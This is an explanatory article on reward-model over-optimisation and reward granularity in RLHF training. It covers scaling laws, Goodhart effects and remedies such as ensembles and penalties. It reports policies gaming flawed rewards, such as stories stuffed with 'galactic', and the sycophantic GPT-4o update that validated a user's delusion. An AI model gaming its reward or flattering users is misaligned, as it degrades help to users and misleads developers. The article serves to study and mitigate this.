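# Reward-model over-optimisation and reward granularity in training language models

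## How a language model is trained on a reward, and what granularity means

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. For qualities that no formula captures, such as helpfulness, the score comes from a second model, called the reward model, trained to imitate human preferences. Reward-model over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the score still rises while the answers get worse. Reward granularity is how fine the score's distinctions are, for instance whether a whole answer gets one number or each sentence gets its own.

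The method took its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares it with a newer, related method in which a rule, such as a check of the final answer, replaces the learned reward model. Both methods otherwise train the language model in much the same way.

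### A prompt, two responses and a score

Suppose a user asks how much rice ten people need if a recipe for four takes 300 g, and how to store the leftovers. The model replies, "One person needs 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g. Ten people need 10 × 75 = 750 g. Leftover cooked rice keeps for two days on the counter." The arithmetic is right, but the last sentence is bad advice because bacteria that survive cooking multiply in rice at room temperature. On another try, the model does the same arithmetic but ends with "Put leftover rice in the fridge within an hour and eat it the next day." We will call the first reply the counter answer and the second the fridge answer.

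The user's question is the prompt, and each answer is a response. A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one of them. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

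In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, so the model being trained, $\pi$, is the policy. We can think of it as a probability distribution over responses. The counter answer and the fridge answer each have some probability, and training moves probability from one to the other.

Developers collect comparisons between responses to learn how to adjust the model. A labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which makes a preference pair of one chosen and one rejected response. Labellers often rank more than two responses at a time. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

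The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that an item wins a comparison with probability equal to its share of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

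Only the difference counts. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a score means little except beside another score for the same prompt.

The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number (a scalar), usually at the last token. It learns by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over many pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose it gives the chosen fridge answer 1.5 and the rejected counter answer 0.4. The difference of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance that a labeller prefers the fridge answer, and the loss on this pair is 0.29. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.39, and the next update would raise the fridge answer's score relative to the counter answer's. The labeller may have rejected the counter answer for its last sentence alone, but the data only show which answer was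 chosen.

### What training maximises

Training could simply maximise the average score. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the current policy's responses, measured in nats. If training has made the fridge answer twenty times as probable, that response contributes $\log 20$, or about 3 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.3.

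The penalty exists because a reward model is most reliable near the text it was trained on. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) lists keeping the policy's output close to that text as one of the penalty's purposes. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so a policy that keeps changing soon produces responses that require the reward model to extrapolate. According to Lambert, many training setups for reasoning models now turn the penalty off.

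Another way to pursue a high score is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. It means sampling n responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Sixteen attempts at the rice question would probably include some that recommend the fridge, and a decent reward model would pick one of those. A reward model that scores confident wrong answers too highly would pick the most confident wrong answer of the sixteen, so best-of-n exposes flaws in a reward as well as training does.

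### From score to update

Training proper changes the policy's parameters $\theta$, and most of the algorithms in use share one basic step:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient is the direction in which token $y_t$ becomes more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better that token was than expected. Training makes the token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $A_t$.

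Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network, the value function, to predict at each token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome is than the value function predicted. In the usual setup, as *Back to Basics* (2024) describes it, the reward model's score arrives only with the token that ends the response, and earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. A good value function can still identify which earlier tokens made a high score less likely. If its prediction drops sharply at "on the counter", those tokens get a negative advantage. PPO also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved past a set margin in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective, so the token stops contributing to the update.

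Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, objects that a value function is typically as large as the policy, and that a score on the last token alone makes it hard to train one that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and measures each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

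If the reward is 1 for stating 750 g and 0 otherwise, and three of four responses to the rice question are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right response then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so if the counter answer is among the three, training reinforces "on the counter" as strongly as "750 g". If all four responses are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

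### Kinds of reward

An *outcome reward* is a single reward for a complete response, given at its end. The 0.4 for the counter answer is an example. This kind of reward is sparse because no earlier token receives one.

A *verifiable reward* is an outcome reward that a rule computes, for instance by comparing the response with a known answer or running tests. A rule that checks for 750 g but not for storage gives the counter answer full marks.

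A *segment reward* is a reward for one part of a response, such as a phrase or a sentence. The counter answer's three sentences might receive +0.3, +0.3 and −0.9.

A *process reward model* scores each step of reasoning, often as correct, neutral or incorrect. It would score the division and the multiplication as correct, but it might not give a useful score for the storage advice, because that isn't a step in a calculation.

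A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a judgement of a response, and a program then extracts a score from that judgement. For example, the model might write that the quantity is right but that rice left out for two days is unsafe, and end with a score of four out of ten.

These categories overlap. A reward model can write out its judgement or output only a number, and either type can score a whole response or a single step, so Pan and colleagues treat architecture and granularity as separate dimensions. Lambert reserves the term "outcome reward model" for a model that predicts, at every token, whether the response will end in a correct answer. Such a model outputs many scores, but it learns them from one label per response, copied onto each token.

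Even when each step has its own score, the credit a token receives may depend on other steps. In the process-supervised version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose the three sentences of the counter answer have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1. Tokens in the first sentence then get an advantage of 0, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third −1. Training therefore makes the correct multiplication less likely because a bad sentence follows it.

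### Three senses of granularity

Researchers use "granularity" for at least three properties of a reward, and results about one are easy to mistake for results about another.

Granularity most commonly means how many points in the response receive their own reward. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, a step-level reward arrives at the last token of each step, and a token-level reward arrives at every token. Finer rewards of this kind are not automatically better. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that coherence and overall quality emerge at the sentence level, while individual tokens mostly affect local precision. The rice example supports this, because the sentence is dangerous even though the word "counter" is harmless.

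Granularity can also mean the number of values that a reward can take. A strict grader gives the counter answer 0 or 1, while a more lenient one might give it 0.7. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) uses "reward granularity" in this sense when training a model to click on the right element of a screen. Rewards with two, four, six and eight levels led to average scores of 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8, differences too small to act on. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) found a similarly small effect when it replaced an exact-match reward with partial credit for overlapping words. A small model averaged 48.2 across five question-answering benchmarks with partial credit, compared with 48.0 with exact match.

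In other work, the number of values the reward could take mattered a great deal. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a pass/fail reward so strict that only 21 of 6,000 responses earned any reward. Responses that met about nine tenths of the grading criteria got zero, the same as the worst responses, so most groups gave GRPO no differences in reward to compare. A loose threshold causes a different problem. When *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduced a continuous score for locating objects in images to pass/fail, the trained models did well near the chosen threshold and poorly at stricter ones, because the reward no longer separated a barely acceptable bounding box from a nearly perfect one. A coarse reward seems to work if it still distinguishes between the responses that the policy actually writes.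 *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly advises that pass/fail is fine if the task is truly pass/fail and the model already succeeds some of the time.

The word "dense" is ambiguous in the same way. It usually describes rewards given at many places in a response, but *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses it for whole-response scores that can take many values. The paper tests a rule that adjusts rewards for response length. On stored responses, the rule turned encouragement into discouragement, or the reverse, in 11.73% of cases with many-valued scores and in 0.30% after the scores were converted to pass/fail. This result concerns how many values a score can take and has no direct bearing on rewards for sentences or steps.

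The last sense of granularity is the number of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats splitting a broad goal into checklist items as a separate form of granularity, because the items can all apply to the same whole response. A checklist for the rice question might have four items: correct quantity, visible working, safe storage advice and brevity. The counter answer meets three of them. The item scores are usually then combined in a weighted sum, which is 0.75 with equal weights, so the policy still receives one number at the end of the response. The checklist changes how the judge arrives at that number, but the number does not show that the problem is in the third sentence.

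| Reward for the counter answer | Places | Possible values | Criteria | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for "750 g" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Scalar preference score | 1 | any number | 1, unstated | 0.4 |
| Four-item checklist, averaged | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Score per sentence | 3 | any number | 1, unstated | +0.3, +0.3, −0.9 |

Some designs are fine-grained in more than one sense. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trains a separate reward model for each category of error, each of which gives rewards at many points in the text. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) starts from criteria for the whole response and traces them back to particular tokens. For the rice question, either approach could in principle mark the sentence about the counter as unsafe.

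### A wrong reward and an uninformative one

A single score per response can fail in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

The reward model can score some answers wrongly. Suppose it favours short, confident statements and gives the counter answer 1.5 and the fridge answer 0.4. Training will then teach the policy to recommend the counter, and more training will strengthen that tendency. Such errors are common enough to matter. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data was not used to train them. Part of the shortfall is disagreement among people, since the labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and the rest is error that a policy can learn to exploit.

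The score can also be right but give little information about which part of the response earned it. Here the reward model correctly scores the fridge answer above the counter answer, but the policy gets no signal that two sentences were fine and one was not. Training still moves in the right direction on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that if a response's score is the sum of underlying token rewards, discounted or not, then whole-response scores alone give an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. Over enough samples, good arithmetic appears alongside both good and bad storage advice, and only the bad advice consistently lowers the score. However, the estimate is noisier, so training needs more samples.

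A finer reward addresses the second failure directly, because it shows where the credit belongs. Its effect on the first is unknown until someone measures it, and there are plausible arguments both ways. Finer labels might produce a more accurate reward, because marking one sentence as unsafe gives the reward model a clearer training signal than preferring the other answer. But a reward model that favours confident statements will score the counter sentence just as highly when it scores that sentence alone, and a policy that faces many scores has many targets to exploit.

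*What Broke & Why* describes a case where a reward with finer-grained values, rather than finer-grained placement, fixed one of the two failures but not the other. A search agent, a model that answers questions with the help of a search tool, was trained on a graded score for word overlap with the reference answer. The graded score restored differences between responses, so the algorithm again had something to learn from. Used alone, however, it also led the agent to spam the tool until training collapsed, because the score did not penalise searching or require the answer to be based on what the searches found.

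## Measuring when a reward model has been over-optimised

The reward curve rises in the same way whether a training run is going well or exploiting a wrong reward. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model validated almost anything, including one user's belief that they were both a god and a prophet. Lambert's *Lecture 9* recounts that offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, though expert testers said it felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

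Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts. Detecting the problem therefore requires scoring the policy's responses by a standard other than that reward model, even when the prompts are held out from training.

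### An experiment with two reward models

Measuring over-optimisation against human judgement, the obvious standard, takes a great many labels because the changes between checkpoints are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, producing 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held out a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

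They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both models. The gold model did not influence the optimisation. On average, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Many later measurements of over-optimisation follow this design.

The pattern holds on average, but individual prompts can look quite different. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest out of ten samples, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred samples, the top answer was about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

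Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. Lambert describes an alternative that uses human labels directly. Researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored the policy with both. However, two such models can share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that both had the same pretraining data, so the comparison may understate how far the policy had exploited its reward.

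The method does not depend on how the proxy produces its score, so it also suits process reward models and judges that write out their reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied it to such judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and found that training against the more accurate judges often produced worse policies.

### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence of the optimised policy from its starting point. For best-of-n they could calculate the divergence in advance. Rank every response that the policy might give to a prompt from worst to best by proxy score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, whereas the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$ at rank $u$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen responses:

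$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$ for the best of $n$. Ties between responses make the true divergence smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound.

The laws use the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the natural unit because the best achievable reward rises linearly with it when scores are normally distributed. The policy that best trades reward against a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales. If the scores of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, this reweighting raises the mean score by $\sigma^2/\lambda$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\lambda^2$ nats. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives a gain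 of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is a straight line in $d$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact maximum for any distribution of scores and recovers this line as the normal case. A gold reward that bends away from a straight line is therefore a sign that something other than diminishing returns is affecting it.

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted start from such a line and subtract from it:

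$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast gold reward rises at the start of optimisation, and $\beta$ is how quickly that rate of improvement declines. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

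With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks where its derivative, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gold reward there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 148 samples by the KL formula.

| Samples $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
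|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these constants, 16 samples give nine tenths of the possible gain. Going from 148 samples to 1,000 makes the answer slightly worse and takes nearly seven times the computation.

For reinforcement learning the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 0.66$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the peak is at about 11 nats and is nearly as high as in the best-of-n example. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, a small error in the fit causes a large error in the predicted stopping point. If $\beta$ were 0.25 instead, the peak would move to about 27 nats. The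 law also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold there.

The best-of-n law predicted new data well. It was chosen using data up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), before data up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats) was collected. No satisfactory formula was found for the proxy score, although it looks almost linear in $d$.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models give a higher peak and a slower fall. Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and found that the best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, they could keep $\alpha$ the same for every reward model and let only $\beta$ shrink as size increased. According to that fit, a larger reward model is no better at the start of a PPO run, and its advantage appears as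 the run goes on.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect if larger policies are better at exploiting a reward model. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

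When over-optimisation is measured against KL, the results depend heavily on the optimisation method. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score, roughly ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the curves. This is partly because best-of-n uses KL efficiently. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on a safety task and a summarisation task, it came close to the greatest reward possible for each amount of KL, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. A policy can drift in ways that change neither the proxy score nor the gold score, and this drift still adds to the KL. A KL limit that is safe for one algorithm therefore can't be carried over to another. PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though PPO reaches a somewhat higher gold peak.

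In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty made the policy stop drifting sooner but did not change the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy, so it had the same effect as stopping early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards, because it raised the proxy score at each distance. These results are awkward for common practice, since Lambert calls the penalty the main tool against over-optimisation.

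In theory, a weak penalty is dangerous because the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, overrating a response by 0.3 makes it $e^3$, or about twenty, times as probable relative to the others as it should be. A stronger penalty shrinks that factor, but it shrinks the boost to good responses in the same way. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the training settings, but later experiments with a single reward model gave similar results. I will describe them when I discuss ensembles.

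### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It covers several mechanisms, and not all of them can bend a curve downwards. Regressional Goodhart is the simplest. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, $\hat{X} = X + Z$, with both parts normally distributed. Choosing a response for its high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

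$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If both averages are zero and the noise has half the variance of the gold score, the fraction is two thirds. A response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 4. Both proxy scores are too high, but the response with the higher one is still expected to be better. The fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall.

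Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. That rule works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, after which extra length raises the reward but lowers quality. On this interpretation, regressional Goodhart accounts for the shortfall in $\alpha$ and extremal Goodhart for most of $\beta$. The split is inferred from the fitted curves, since the experiment did not isolate either mechanism.

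If developers retrain the reward model on fresh labels $k$ times during a run, and each round covers an equal share of the distance $d$ with unchanged constants, the reinforcement-learning law predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d \log k$. Retraining reduces only the $\beta$ part of the damage. The prediction can't hold for large $k$, because each round would then cover so little distance that it would fall in the region near zero where the law breaks down.

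### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. Its implicit reward for a response is the log of the ratio between the response's probabilities under the trained and starting policies, up to scaling. One might hope that this avoids over-optimisation, since there is no separate reward model to exploit.

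Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found that win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL constraint. As the gold standard, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. When the constraint was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

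The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much firmer than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning law.

The fall has a different cause here. The loss depends only on how the responses in the data compare with one another, and does not determine the probability of any other response. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other the reverse. Splitting the probability equally between those two responses minimises the loss, but so does putting all of it on the third, which no labeller has seen.

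The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model resisted better, especially with IPO. This needn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size had a weak effect. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models resisted over-optimisation longest.

### How far the data lets training go

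Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. If $M$ comparisons went into the reward model and the policy may move $K$ nats from its start, the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Their argument treats alignment as choosing from a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. Two ceilings follow. Moving $K$ nats can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the straight line in $d$ again. The data set the other ceiling. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the policy knows nothing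 about the rest. At best it picks the finest of those $2pM$, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Together these give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The paper also constructs a dataset and a policy that come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of this bound when both budgets are large.

This implies that optimisation should stop at a KL budget $K$ that grows in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget misses some of the available improvement, while a larger one relies on distinctions that the reward model's data cannot support. With $p = 1$, 3,000 comparisons justify about 8 nats and 300,000 justify about 12.6. A hundred times the data thus adds 4.6 nats and raises the ceiling on the gain by only a quarter. For best-of-n, where KL is close to $\log n - 1$, the useful number of samples grows at most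 in proportion to the number of comparisons.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so we can use the rule to adjust a budget when the dataset grows, but not to set the first budget. The formula also levels off where real gold rewards fall. It describes what the data could support if the policy used the data ideally, and a reward model that extrapolates badly will do worse.

A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ fit about equally well, at 99.0%. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ when the labels were free of noise.

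These fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the claim about data more directly than the advice on when to stop. The larger datasets had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result may be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons. The experiments also selected and reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy. It is an open question whether PPO, which uses much more KL, follows the same rule.

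### Remedies that keep one score per answer

Stopping at the peak limits the damage but doesn't improve the reward model. Other remedies try to raise or delay the peak, and several still use a single score for each response.

One method is to train several reward models and distrust their scores where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models give the counter answer from the rice example 1.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and give the fridge answer scores from 0.4 to 0.5 that average 0.45. The counter answer has the higher mean, 0.5 to 0.45, because one model is badly wrong. The fridge answer has the higher lowest score, 0.4 to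 0.1, and also comes out ahead when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, 0.45 to 0.37.

Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule when using best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. When they mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate human disagreement, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single model, although the plain mean still over-optimised. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

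Ensembles fail where their members agree on a mistake. Using human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately beat those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like the ones Coste and colleagues used. Policies still exploited the separately pretrained ensembles. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the members' errors average out to zero, a large enough ensemble leads to the same policy as the gold reward, but errors that the members share remain however many members there are.

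InfoRM changes what a single reward model can pay attention to. As Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, set it up, the model first compresses a response $X$ into a short internal representation $S$, and computes the score from $S$ alone. Training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \gamma\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $Y$ is the human preference, $I$ measures shared information and $\gamma$ sets the balance. The representation earns credit for predicting the preference and pays for every other detail of the response that it carries. This is an information bottleneck, and the hope is that it squeezes out the features that a policy would later exploit. On a test of helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred responses from the policy trained with InfoRM in 54.5% of comparisons with a standard reward model, and preferred the standard one in 12.0%. Against an ensemble the margin was narrower, at 43.1% to 23.8%. A bottleneck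 of this kind has no means of telling why a feature predicts preferences, so a habit that labellers reliably reward, such as length, can still pass through.

The compressed representation can also be used to detect over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues noticed that over-optimised responses are far from the starting policy's responses in that space. Their cluster separation index adds up those distances, and in a run with a standard reward model it jumped between steps 600 and 700. Developers can use the index to decide when to stop training early without a gold model, but it requires regular passes over test data and detects over-optimisation with some delay.

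*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Dynalize, the most recent of these remedies, which corrects the reward during training without changing the reward model. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for suspicious habits among those that the reward model favours, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Penalties that no longer apply to any response drop off the list.

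The tests covered counselling replies and short stories, with outside benchmarks as the gold standard. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Late in training, the penalties raised the counselling benchmark score from 3.39 to 3.84 and the writing benchmark score from 56.0 to 60.8. They lowered the reward model's own score in both tasks.

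Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model. To the 30,000 original training examples, they added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good counselling replies with ones showing the habits they had found. The new model's accuracy on test data hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained on it still over-optimised, mostly through new habits. Penalties written during training can target new habits as they emerge, but only after a habit has become common enough to show up in a sample of 32 responses.

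## What a single score per answer costs in learning

The remedies above try to make the score more trustworthy, but most still give the policy one number per response. Even if that number is right, it doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it. Identifying those tokens is called credit assignment. With only one score per response, it requires comparing many responses, so training needs more of them.

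### One weight for every token

Leaving the KL penalty aside, training follows the gradient of the expected reward. When the reward $R$ arrives only at the end, that gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

The second equality uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. $R$ doesn't depend on $t$, so it multiplies every token's term equally.

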